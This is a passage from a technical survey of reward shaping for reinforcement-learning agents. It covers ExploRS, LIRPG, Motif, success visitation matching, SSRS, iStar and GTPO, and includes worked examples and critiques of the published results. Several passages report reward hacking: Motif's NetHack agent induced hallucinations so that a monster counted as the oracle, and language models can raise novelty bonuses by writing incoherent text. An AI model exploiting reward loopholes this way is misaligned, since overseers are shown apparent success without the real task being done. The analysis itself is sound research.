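The improvement was large in every setting except MAPPO with eight agents. But even with 32 agents, the higher coefficient produced only about one target per agent in 256 steps. With 8 or 16 agents, the standard deviation across test episodes exceeded the average. Abboud and Gal tested only the trained policy with the median reward in each setting, so the figures don't measure variation between training runs.

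The extrinsic reward also contributed to the oscillation. An agent that moved back and forth collected the environment's own 0.01 on about half of its steps, so it earned more than it would have by standing still. An agent that kept following its path would have earned about twice as much. Abboud and Gal report throughput only for agents trained with ARMS, so their results don't show whether agents trained on the delayed reward alone oscillated too. They note that higher coefficients could lower the total reward at the end of training, even though the agents reached more targets.

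More varied actions helped these agents because small rewards were nearby and the targets were within reach. But in a lock with 20 choices, an agent that chooses each option with equal probability still needs about a million episodes to succeed. If it remembered which choices had ended earlier episodes and avoided them, it would succeed by its 21st episode at the latest. The failed runs contain this information, but SORS cannot use it because the runs all tie.

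## Adding an exploration bonus to the learned reward

A run that fails at the tenth choice of a lock has the same return as one that fails at the first, but it has passed through more new states. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching those states. In ExploRS, Devidze and colleagues add such a bonus to the extrinsic and learned rewards, so the agent has a reward to pursue before its first success.

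### A reward with three parts

When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s', ExploRS gives it the reward

R(s, a) + r(s, a) + B(s').

R is the extrinsic reward, r is the learned reward and B is the exploration bonus. The bonus depends on how often the agent has visited the state:

B(s) = λ/√N(s), where N(s) = (λ/B_max)² + the number of visits to s.

The constant λ sets the size of the bonus, and the first term in N(s) limits the bonus to B_max for a state the agent has never visited. Devidze and colleagues set both constants to 1, so the bonus for a state starts at 1 and falls to 0.71 after one visit, 0.5 after three and 0.1 after 99.

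Suppose each position in the lock and each kind of failure counts as a separate state. If the agent's first run fails at the tenth choice, it collects a bonus of 1 ten times, but only once if it fails at the first choice. The bonus therefore rewards getting further.

ExploRS also differs from SORS in learning its reward without ranking trajectories. It estimates how a change in the learned reward would affect the agent's extrinsic return, and changes the reward in the direction that increases that return. This idea comes from LIRPG.

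### LIRPG: judging a reward by its effect on learning

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, start from the view that the best learned reward for an agent is the one that leads it to the highest extrinsic return. Their method, LIRPG, applies to policy-gradient agents, which improve by adjusting the parameters of the policy directly. Write θ for the policy's parameters, w for the learned reward's parameters and J for the expected extrinsic return. Each round has two updates:

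1. Change θ to θ', in the direction that increases the sum of extrinsic and learned rewards.
2. Change w in the direction that would have made θ' better under the extrinsic reward alone.

The second update uses the chain rule:

dJ/dw = (dJ/dθ') · (dθ'/dw).

The last factor measures how the learned reward changed the policy, and the one before it measures how that change affects the extrinsic return. The learned reward for an action goes up if a higher reward would have made the agent choose that action more often and choosing it more often raises the extrinsic return. Strictly, the second update requires new runs from the changed policy, but LIRPG reuses the old runs and reweights them to correct for the difference.

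Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to an agent called A2C and trained it on 15 Atari games, with five runs per game. The combination beat plain A2C in all 15, and in nine of them the improvement exceeded 10% on a human-normalised scale. The comparison somewhat favoured LIRPG, because the researchers searched 24 combinations of its settings and plotted the best results, while A2C kept its default settings. They had also chosen games in which A2C was already known to perform well, so the tests did not cover games where exploration is hard.

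They then trained PPO agents on five MuJoCo robots with rewards delayed by 20 steps, the same modification that Memarian and colleagues later used to test SORS. LIRPG significantly improved performance on four robots and made it worse on Ant. They also trained policies on the learned reward alone, as SORS does. These policies performed about as well as those trained on the sum of the learned and delayed rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah.

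LIRPG optimizes a reward only for its effect on the next policy update, although a reward can influence learning for much longer. A follow-up, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), optimizes the reward for its long-term effect on how an agent learns.

### How ExploRS updates its learned reward

ExploRS has the same two levels. The outer level chooses w to maximise the expected extrinsic return, and the inner level describes how the agent responds:

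maximise J(π_θ(w)) over w, where θ(w) is the result of one learning step under R + r + B.

Here π_θ(w) is the policy with parameters θ(w). The outer objective includes only the extrinsic reward, so a learned reward does not improve the objective by making the agent collect exploration bonuses.

Computing the agent's response exactly would require the gradient of its policy, which limits LIRPG to policy-gradient agents. Devidze and colleagues replace the real agent with a simplified one that has a separate parameter for every combination of state and action, takes a single learning step and considers only the immediate reward. The update then becomes

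w ← w + η · E[μ(s, a) · A(s, a) · ∇(r(s, a) − r̄(s))].

The learning rate η sets the size of the update, E is the average over the agent's behaviour, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to w. μ(s, a) is how often the policy reaches state s and takes action a, and r̄(s) is the average learned reward over the actions the policy might take in s. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected extrinsic return after taking action a in s, minus the expected extrinsic return from s under the current policy. The update therefore raises the learned reward for a relative to the other actions when the advantage is positive, and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

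In practice, ExploRS estimates the advantage as the actual return from that point in a run minus the prediction of a *critic*. The critic is a function trained to estimate the policy's expected extrinsic return from each state. ExploRS also drops the state's frequency from μ and keeps only the action's probability.

Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor steps left or right with equal probability. The critic predicts zero everywhere, each combination of cell and action has its own learned reward, and η is 1. The agent then walks straight to the goal for the first time. This one success raises the learned reward for stepping right in every cell along the way and lowers it for stepping left. From cell 3, the return is 1, so each learned reward changes by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. From cell 0, the return is 0.729, so each changes by about 0.18.

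As the critic improves, a success becomes less surprising. If the critic predicts 0.8 in cell 3, another success raises the learned reward for stepping right by only 0.05, while a step left that leads to failure lowers the learned reward for stepping left by 0.2.

Before the agent first succeeds, the returns and the critic's predictions are both zero, so the advantage is zero and the learned reward doesn't change. The bonus B doesn't depend on w, so it can't change the learned reward directly either. It can only help the agent find a run with a non-zero return.

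### The training loop

Devidze and colleagues adapted their training loop from SORS:

1. After every second run, train the policy on the current sum of the three rewards, using the latest five runs.
2. Run the policy once and store the trajectory in a buffer that holds ten runs.
3. At longer intervals, use the buffer to update the learned reward and the critic. In the simplest experiments, this happened after every fifth run.
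4. Add the states from the new run to the visit counts.

In the experiments, the counts were updated at every step, so a state's bonus could shrink within a single run. To keep training stable, the loop updates the policy more often than the learned reward. Any learning algorithm can use the resulting reward, because the update needs only recorded runs and the agent's action probabilities.

Counting visits is simple when there are few states. But in a continuous space, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, so the designer has to decide which states to treat as the same. This choice builds in some knowledge of the task, even though Devidze and colleagues describe ExploRS as fully self-supervised.

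### What the chain theorem says

Devidze and colleagues analyse a chain with n₁ states to the right of the start and n₂ to the left. The agent can step left or right. A step right from the last state on the right gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Stepping off the left end also ends the run but gives nothing. The theorem compares how many steps four versions of an agent need to learn the best policy:

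| Reward used in addition to the extrinsic reward | Steps according to the theorem | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | At least 524,288 |
| Learned reward | At least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | At least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | At most 62 |

The analysis simplifies every component. The bonus starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor at each visit, instead of following λ/√N. It affects which action the agent picks next but not its estimates of future return. The learned reward is a potential-based shaping term whose potential for each state comes from the discounted return in a successful run. This reward is zero until the agent succeeds.

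The agent with only the bonus always prefers a new state to one it has just left, so it never turns back during its first run. If it goes right first, it succeeds after 21 steps. The bonus is then higher on the left, so the next run goes 41 steps to the other end. The agent keeps alternating, and each success passes information about the goal back by one state. It needs 20 round trips of 62 steps, or 1,240 steps in total.

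In the theorem, the bonus leads the agent to its first success. If the agent also has the learned reward, that success marks the whole route, so the agent needs no others. Even if it tries the left end first, it has learned the best policy after 41 + 21 = 62 steps.

### Why the exponential bound is too high

An ordinary random walk reaches the goal of this chain much sooner than the first two rows suggest. The proof, which Devidze repeats in the 2024 thesis, puts the chance of success in a single run at

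(1/2)^n₁ + (1/2)^(n₁ + 2) + (1/2)^(n₁ + 4) + …

It then bounds this sum by (1/2)^(n₁ − 1), which leads to the 2^(n₁ − 1) in the theorem. The sum has one term for each possible length of a successful run, but each term covers only one path of that length. With n₁ = 20, a run that makes one step left takes 22 steps to reach the last state on the right. The step left can come at any of 20 points, so there are 20 such paths, and there are many more for longer runs.

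Counting all the paths gives a very different result. A random walk reaches the right end before it falls off the left end in 41 of 61 runs, or about 67%. Including failed runs, the first success takes about 1,220 steps on average. The agent with no shaping needs 20 successes to learn the whole route, but each is easier than the one before. In total, it needs about 11,700 steps.

| Additional reward | Theorem | Random walk with all paths counted |
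|---|---|---|
| None | At least 524,288 | About 11,700 |
| Learned reward | At least 524,288 | About 1,220 |
| Exploration bonus | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Both | At most 62 | At most 62 |

On this chain, the learned reward alone is therefore about as fast as the bonus alone, and the combination is about 20 times faster than either. The exponential bound would be correct if stepping left ended the run, because the agent would then have to make every choice correctly, as it does in the lock in the previous section. On a chain where the agent can turn back, it loses only a few steps when it makes a mistake.

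### Tests on three small environments

Devidze and colleagues tested ExploRS on three navigation tasks:

| | CHAIN | ROOM | LINEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Walk 20 states to the right | Reach a corner of a grid with four rooms | Pick the correct key out of ten, then reach the goal |
| Steps per episode | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Agent | REINFORCE or Q-learning, with tables | REINFORCE, with tables | REINFORCE, with neural networks |
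| Runs averaged | 20 | 20 | 30 |

REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In all three tasks, 5% of actions were random, and an agent at the goal could keep collecting a reward of 1 until the episode ended. Each task had a version with a distractor that gave a reward of 0.01. In CHAIN, the distractor was 15 states to the left of the start. In LINEK, an agent got the 0.01 reward for reaching the goal without the correct key.

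The researchers compared six rewards, all of which included the extrinsic reward:

| Reward | Learned reward | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | None | No |
| SORS variant | Fitted to rankings | No |
| LIRPG variant | Adjusted by its effect on extrinsic return, with long look-ahead | No |
| Learned reward only | Adjusted by its effect on extrinsic return, through immediate rewards only | No |
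| Bonus only | None | Yes |
| ExploRS | Same as in "learned reward only" | Yes |

ExploRS did better than the other rewards on CHAIN with both agents and on LINEK, with and without distractors. Devidze and colleagues report the same pattern on ROOM. The comparison with "learned reward only" and "bonus only" is the most informative because each lacks a single component of ExploRS, and both did worse than the full method.

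On LINEK with distractors, the SORS variant, the LIRPG variant and the learned reward on its own all did worse than no shaping. These learned rewards drew the agent towards the small reward it had already found. In CHAIN, an agent that moves at random reaches the distractor with time to collect its reward in about one episode in 60, but reaches the goal in only about one in 1,000, so most of its early evidence points towards the distractor.

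The size of the bonus helps explain why ExploRS escaped. The bonus was 1 for a new state, a hundred times the distractor's reward, and fell to 0.01 only after about 10,000 visits to that state. In LINEK, the learned reward could add at most 0.1 per step, so exploration dominated early training.

The experiments used modified versions of both older methods. The SORS variant added the extrinsic reward and favoured pairs of runs with different returns, so it trained less on ties. These changes probably helped it. The LIRPG variant was a version of ExploRS's own learned reward that looked further ahead, and it did not use LIRPG's original method of computing gradients. On LINEK, it looked further ahead only from the starting state, to save computation and reduce noise. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the original LIRPG would have performed.

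The environments were also very small. CHAIN has 61 states. For LINEK, the researchers divided the line into ten segments, which gives about 110 combinations of segment and keys to count. Even without a bonus, an agent in CHAIN would have some successes to learn from, since random behaviour that reaches the goal once per 1,000 episodes would do so about 30 times in the 30,000 episodes of training. Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that ExploRS needs tests in more complex environments, a more principled way to combine its two additions, and an analysis of whether training converges.

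### When new observations teach the agent nothing

An agent trained only on an exploration bonus can also be drawn to novelty unrelated to its goal. The standard example is the *noisy TV*, a screen that changes channels at random. Each picture is new or unpredictable, so the agent can watch it forever instead of looking for the goal.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) explains the failure in terms of the value of information, which is how much the agent's knowledge raises its expected return. A bonus for surprising observations treats both searching an empty part of a maze and watching random channels as progress, but only the search has value, because it leaves a smaller area to search.

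A bonus that shrinks with repetition might seem to solve the problem. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that it need not. They describe a machine whose alarm may go off once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or may stay silent for ever. The agent's first action puts the machine into one of two permanent modes:

- In *inspection* mode, the agent immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
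- In *play* mode, the agent doesn't get this answer, but it can press buttons that change a digit on the display. The digit appears in a random colour.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It learns more about the machine from inspection, because it already knows how the display works and could imitate the display's random colours with coin flips. An agent that skips inspection cannot make up for it later, because the alarm might still ring however long it has been silent.

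There are four possible observations, and the bonus for an observation that has occurred n times before is 1/√(n + 1). Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection. This is because nearly every observation after inspection is a blank display with a silent alarm, whereas in play mode the agent can spread its observations over several types and keep each count lower. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects can collect a total bonus of at most about 16, while one that keeps playing collects about 24.

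The bonus for each observation fades in this example, unlike the bonus for a noisy TV that always shows new pictures. But it fades more slowly in play mode, which is enough to make the uninformative choice better. Viteri and colleagues also examined rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs. Two of these, one based on information gain and the other on a quadratic measure of belief change, favoured inspection at every discount factor below 1.

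The theorem applies to policies that maximise the bonus alone, in an environment with no extrinsic reward. It doesn't show that ExploRS would fail in the same way, because extrinsic and learned rewards could eventually outweigh the bonus. But before the first success, the bonus is the only informative part of the ExploRS reward, so an agent could skip inspection and be unable to reverse that choice. Time limits also matter, because over an infinite period every policy's total bonus is infinite and its average bonus per step is zero, so neither measure distinguishes between the two modes.

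LINEK has a mild form of this problem. An agent that picks a wrong key gets one of nine useless keys at random, and each one is new according to the visit counts. With so few keys, the novelty soon runs out. Camera images vary in far more irrelevant ways, so with them an exploration bonus depends much more on which differences between states it counts.

Language models can exploit novelty bonuses too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that some measures of novelty count surprising words as useful exploration, so a model can raise its bonus by writing incoherent text. It also warns that such bonuses need to be carefully balanced against the task reward.

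Lidayan and colleagues propose a safer bonus. It is the usual potential-based shaping term, but the potential can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. For example, the potential might be the number of different states the agent has visited. They prove that if the potential has an upper limit and never decreases, an agent cannot settle on a policy that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the original one. The ExploRS bonus doesn't have this form, although it fades towards zero in an environment with few states.

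### Motif: preferences from a language model

Another way to explore usefully is to reward only new events that are likely to matter. Identifying these events requires some knowledge of the task. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) obtained that knowledge from a language model. They tested their method on NetHack, a difficult computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and sees short messages such as "The door opens."

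Motif works in three stages:

1. Show Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of messages from recorded games and ask which it prefers. It may also choose neither.
2. Fit a reward to these preferences with the same Bradley–Terry loss as T-REX, except that each comparison is between two single messages. If the language model chose neither, the loss pulls their rewards together.
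3. Train a new agent on the learned reward, with or without the extrinsic reward.

The ranking doesn't depend on the agent's returns, so Motif can reward progress before the first success. But the recorded games came from agents trained on the game's score, and those agents had already done some exploration. Klissarov and colleagues kept the learned reward frozen while the new agent trained.

The agent would otherwise be able to collect the reward for the same message repeatedly. Motif therefore uses

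r(message)/N(message)^β if r(message) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise.

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and β controls how quickly the reward falls. The threshold ε removes low rewards, which are more likely to be noise. ExploRS adds its bonus to the learned reward, so the agent gets a bonus for any new state. Motif instead divides the learned reward by a count, so the agent gets nothing for a new message unless the language model's preferences gave that message a high enough reward.

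Agents trained on Motif's reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score. Adding the score to the reward improved the results further. In two harder tasks, the environment gave a reward only when the agent reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Motif made significant progress on both. Agents trained on the environment's reward alone never succeeded, even with a bonus from Random Network Distillation (RND), which rewards states where a network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network. Motif's preferences for events such as opening doors led the agent deeper, while rewarding general novelty was not enough. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate.

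The hardest task was to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, Motif's agent completed the task in about 30% of attempts, but it almost never went beyond the first level. It had learned to kill a particular monster and eat its body, which causes hallucinations. If the agent then survived near another monster without attacking it, that monster could look like the oracle, and the environment counted this as success.

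Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone did not discover the loophole, and agents trained on Motif's reward alone generally played sensibly. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive for thousands of turns, and the extrinsic reward led it to use that skill to exploit the loophole. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. On a version of the task that didn't count hallucinations, Motif still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

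Later work has given the language model a more direct role. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the language model reads a description of the environment and writes the shaping reward as a program. After a short training run, automatic checks look for signs that the reward is failing, and the language model can revise it up to three times.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (September 2026) shows how much Motif depends on having a clear task. It used Motif as a baseline for an agent with no assigned goal. An RND agent collected the data, and a language model compared pairs of episodes. The reward fitted to these comparisons predicted held-out preferences with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance, so it gave the agent nothing useful to learn from. The language model referred to a goal or mission in 78.8% of its answers, although it had no information about one.

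## Other ways to turn outcomes into step-by-step rewards

Once an agent has had some successes, a program can reward single steps by comparing how often each step occurs in successful and failed runs, instead of ranking whole runs. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) use this comparison as a reward, which they call *success visitation matching* (SVM).

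### Rewarding steps that are typical of success

SVM sorts past runs into successes, with an outcome reward of 1, and failures, with 0. Write w⁺(s, a) for the share of steps in successful runs at which the agent took action a in state s, and w⁻(s, a) for the same share in failed runs. The SVM reward is

r(s, a) = R(s) + λ · clip(log(w⁺(s, a)/w⁻(s, a))).

R is the outcome reward, λ sets the weight of the added term, and the clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β. A step twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones adds 0.69λ, and one equally common in both adds nothing. A step that occurs only in successes adds λβ. Any step that has never occurred in a success adds −λβ, even if the agent has never tried it. Unlike an exploration bonus, SVM therefore gives new steps the lowest possible value.

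Counting works only if the agent returns to exactly the same states, which rarely happens with camera images. Tsao and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell which steps came from successful runs. They show it equal numbers of steps from successes and failures. If f is the probability of success that it assigns to a particular step, that step's contribution to the training objective is proportional to

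w⁺ log f + w⁻ log(1 − f).

This is highest where its derivative, w⁺/f − w⁻/(1 − f), is zero. The best classifier therefore has f = w⁺/(w⁺ + w⁻), and its odds f/(1 − f) equal w⁺/w⁻. For example, if a step makes up 3% of the steps in successful runs and 1% of those in failed runs, the classifier should assign it a probability of 0.75, which means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. The ratio comes directly from the classifier, so there is no need to estimate the two frequencies separately.

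If the classifier saw all steps in their natural proportions instead of in equal numbers, f would be the chance that a run containing this step succeeds, and almost every step would get a negative reward while successes are rare. Tsao and colleagues found that equal sampling worked slightly better on average and was essential on three of the seven tasks in one group.

Training alternates between collecting runs, updating the classifier and improving the policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which SSRR uses to get its initial reward, trains a similar classifier. But it uses a fixed set of demonstrations as positive examples, whereas SVM adds each new success to its set.

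### One label per step or one per pair of runs

The five-cell corridor that illustrated SORS also shows how SVM differs from the ranking loss. Run A went straight to the goal, run B made one detour, and run C stayed near the start until time ran out. SORS gets three labels from these runs, one for each pair, and each applies to the difference between the pair's returns. SVM gets 18, one for each step, because every step is labeled with the outcome of its run. The table combines all time steps, as Tsao and colleagues did in their experiments.

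| Step | Share of steps in successes | Share of steps in the failure | Log ratio in SVM | SORS reward after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 0 | 30% | 12.5% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | 20% each | 0% | β | 1 |
| Left from cell 1 | 10% | 12.5% | −0.22 | −1 |
| Left in cell 0 | 0% | 75% | −β | −6 |
| Left from cell 3 (never tried) | 0% | 0% | −β | 0 |

Both methods favour moving right. SORS also ranks A above B, so it penalises the detour. SVM uses binary labels, so it treats A and B as equally successful. Its reward for stepping left from cell 1 is negative only because the failed run also contains that step.

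The last row concerns the step left from cell 3, which let the agent exploit SORS's first reward by going back and forth between cells 2 and 3. While that step is untried, SVM gives it a penalty equal to the reward for the next step right, so the loop gains nothing. But if the agent loops and then reaches the goal, SVM treats the run as a success. The step left then also has a log ratio of β, and the agent receives the maximum reward for every step of the loop. SORS would instead lower the reward for looping, as it did after run D.

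In Tsao and colleagues' theory, every run has the same number of steps, and an agent that reaches the goal waits in a final state for the remaining steps. Only successful runs enter that state, so waiting there also earns the maximum reward, and the agent gains nothing by arriving late. If runs stopped at the goal, the agent would earn more reward by looping than by finishing.

### The theorem and its assumption

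Tsao and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the SVM reward also maximises the chance of success. The theorem assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, that states and actions are countable, and that SVM counts visits separately at each time step. It then holds for any collection of past runs and any positive λ and β.

To see why, suppose the agent reaches a position from which it can no longer succeed in the time left. No past run can have succeeded from there either, so every remaining step adds −λβ, the lowest possible amount. An agent that can still succeed gets at least that much per step, plus 1 if it succeeds, so it never gains by giving up a chance to succeed.

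The SORS theorem requires the learned reward to rank all runs correctly, while this one doesn't depend on the quality of the data. But if the data contains no successes, every step adds −λβ and the agent learns nothing about where the goal is. The proof also relies on exact counts, whereas a neural classifier might give a high reward to a dead end that looks like the route to success.

Random outcomes can break the guarantee. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes, each with ten further steps. The steady route succeeds 75% of the time, and its result becomes clear only at the end. The other route, a gamble, succeeds 60% of the time, and its result is clear immediately after the choice. Past runs took each route equally often, and λ is 0.05 and β is 20, as in Tsao and colleagues' main simulations.

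| | Steady route | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 60% |
| Average added reward per later step | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Expected total SVM reward | 0.95 | 2.58 |

After a lucky gamble, the agent passes only through states that always led to success, so it receives a reward of 1 per step. After an unlucky one, it receives -1 per step. Lucky gambles are more common, so the average reward is positive, and over ten steps the total outweighs the steady route's better chance of success. Tsao and colleagues name determinism as the main limitation of their theory.

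### SVM compared with SORS

Tsao and colleagues tested SVM on 16 tasks from LIBERO-90, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, and three tasks from RoboCasa, in which a robot moves an object from a kitchen counter to a cabinet. The agents started with policies learned from human demonstrations, which reinforcement learning then improved in one of two ways. DSRL learns which random noise to feed into a policy that turns noise into actions, while residual reinforcement learning learns a correction to the policy's actions. The table shows how often the original policy succeeded on each LIBERO task.

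| Scene | Starting success rates |
|---|---|
| Kitchen 1, tasks 6 to 10 | 5%, 52%, 40%, 10%, 20% |
| Kitchen 2, tasks 11 to 17 | 32%, 2%, 8%, 1%, 3%, 22%, 2% |
| Kitchen 3, tasks 18 to 21 | 44%, 15%, 55%, 26% |

Each experiment began with 20 runs of the original policy, so on most tasks the classifier probably had at least one success to learn from. On the four tasks with success rates of 1% to 3%, those 20 runs more likely than not contained no success. But one would be expected within about 100 runs, so even these were not hard-exploration tasks like the 20-choice lock.

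The comparison included SORS, the novelty bonus RND and three other shaping methods:

- SASR, which estimates how likely a state is to belong to a successful run;
- GAIL-Reward, which uses a classifier like SVM's but takes its successes only from the first 20 runs;
- GVL, in which a vision-language model estimates progress from video frames (tested only on LIBERO with DSRL).

Every method added its reward to the outcome reward, so the comparison tests a variant of SORS, not the published version.

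With DSRL, SVM learned faster and reached a higher success rate than the alternatives in all three LIBERO scenes, averaged over three random seeds. With residual learning, it either needed at most half as many samples or finished with a significantly higher success rate. Its final average success rate was above 80% in every scene. On RoboCasa, where the researchers could use only residual learning, SVM reached about 90% success and no other method improved the policy.

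SVM clearly outperforms SORS, but it is uncertain why. If SORS draws pairs at random, about 62% of its pairs are ties between failures when 21% of runs succeed, which is the average starting rate on LIBERO. This rises to 96% when only 2% succeed. SVM always takes half of its training examples from successes, so its advantage may come partly from better sampling rather than from labelling single steps. Testing a version of SORS that pairs each success with a failure would help separate the two explanations.

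RND's weaker results are little evidence of how useful exploration bonuses are before a first success, since these policies could already succeed. GAIL-Reward is a more informative comparison because it differs from SVM mainly in its examples. Its lower scores suggest that adding new successes helps.

In another experiment, Tsao and colleagues trained agents from scratch on two tasks using 200 human demonstrations. SVM did much better than the outcome reward alone, but no better than the imitation method GAIL, which ignored the outcome reward. The demonstrations already provided the successes that SVM would otherwise have had to collect. On one of the tasks, they also replaced some of the failed runs in the classifier's negative examples with successful ones. The more failures they replaced, the more slowly the agent learned, so learning what to avoid was useful too.

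SVM also worked on a real robot arm, where outcomes are not strictly deterministic. It reached success rates above 80% on picking up a toy corn cob, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the outcome reward alone, the robot did not improve on the first two tasks.

### Giving rewards to steps that earned none

SVM learns from failed runs by treating their steps as negative examples. SSRS, the semi-supervised method that Li and colleagues published in January 2025, tries to find steps in the unrewarded data that should have a reward. *Semi-supervised* learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. SSRS treats steps with a non-zero reward as labelled and steps with zero reward as unlabelled.

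SSRS matches an unrewarded step to a reward value the agent has already received by averaging the estimates of two networks, one that uses the current state and action and one that uses the next state. If the confidence threshold is 0.8, estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 for a reward of 100 average 0.85, so the step gets 100, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 average 0.75, so it gets nothing.

The networks learn from the rewarded steps in the usual way. For each unrewarded step, SSRS makes two altered copies of the state, one changed slightly and one changed more. If the networks are confident about both, training moves the prediction for the heavily altered copy towards the prediction for the slightly altered one. This assumes that similar steps deserve similar rewards, which is risky near a goal, because a step that almost succeeds may look like a success and get the full reward. An agent could then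 learn to stay near the goal without reaching it.

Li and colleagues tested SSRS on five Atari games with sparse rewards, using the console's memory as input instead of the screen. They report that SSRS scored higher than RCP, a method that learns policies conditioned on the desired reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, SSRS reached almost twice RCP's best score, but the absolute scores were low. In a separate test on that game, two versions of SSRS had average best scores of 167 and 100, while the novice players whose runs Brown and colleagues used averaged 1,275.

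The comparison with SORS is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues made it only on FetchReach, where each step earns −1 for failure and 0 for success. If implemented exactly as described, SSRS would treat the failures as labelled steps and the successes as unlabelled ones, which is the opposite of its purpose. Unless they shifted the rewards first, SSRS's better result on this task is not evidence that it finds hidden progress in unrewarded steps.

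### Step rewards for language-model agents

Agents built on language models have the same credit problem. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine or a program, and reads the result. Often the only reward depends on the final answer.

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question. It computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not.

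Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without fitting a separate reward function. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) criticizes DPO for giving every intermediate action the same supervision when it compares whole trajectories.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, nevertheless use this kind of loss to get different rewards for different steps. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model alongside the agent. If the agent gives an action a probability of π and the second model gives it q, the step reward is

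r = k · log(q/π),

where k sets the scale. With k = 1, an action that the second model considers twice as likely as the agent does earns 0.69, and one it considers half as likely earns −0.69. The reward is *implicit* because it comes from two sets of probabilities instead of a network that outputs a reward.

iStar pairs successful attempts with unsuccessful ones and trains the second model with the pairwise loss. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its actions, so the loss compares two sums of step rewards, as in T-REX. Within a single pair, every action in the better attempt does get the same push, as the objection to DPO suggests. But over many pairs, the pushes on actions common to good and bad attempts tend to cancel, as they do for shared states in T-REX.

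This form also removes an ambiguity in T-REX. When segments have equal length, adding the same constant to every reward leaves T-REX's loss unchanged. In iStar, the second model's probabilities must add up to 1 in every situation, so the model cannot raise the reward of every action at once. The reward compares the actions available in a situation but does not measure how good the situation itself is.

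Before the first success, iStar has no pairs to learn from. In the conference version of the paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start the second model as a copy of the agent's base model by default, so q equals π and every step reward is zero until training makes the two models differ. These zero rewards don't help the agent explore, but they also don't push it in an arbitrary direction, as a randomly initialised SORS reward does.

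The policy trains on the sum of two advantages, one from the outcome and one from the step rewards. Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The table shows success rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO (similar to GRPO), outcome reward only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
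| PRIME, with a reward for every token | 81.5% | not tested |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar improves substantially on the outcome reward in both tasks. Its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is less certain, because the standard deviations were 2.8 and 3.9 points. In a test with one seed, iStar scored 89.1% on WebShop when it computed separate advantages for the step rewards and the outcome reward, compared with 81.3% when it added the step rewards directly to the outcome reward.

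Liu and colleagues also tested conversations in which each agent had a private goal and GPT-4o scored how well the agent achieved it, from 0 to 10. On the harder scenarios, the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, or by about 2% and 7%. They report these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as 14% and 48%.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes iStar's main advantage as needing no explicit reward model, no critic and no repeated runs from intermediate states. But iStar's second language model takes up memory during training, and Liu and colleagues suggest merging it with the agent.

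### Partial credit for failed attempts

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) scores failed attempts without learning a reward function. Its method, GTPO, trains models to solve problems by writing and running code. GTPO measures how similar the code in each incorrect attempt is to the code in the correct attempts from the same group, and gives the incorrect attempt half the average similarity as its reward.

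Suppose a failed attempt has similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to two correct ones. The average is 0.8, so its final turn gets a reward of 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the turn before it has a return of 0.36, and the one before that 0.324. GTPO also deducts 0.1 for a turn with a formatting error, such as an invalid tool call. Apart from these deductions, the returns of earlier turns differ only because of their distance from the end, so GTPO doesn't identify which turns helped.

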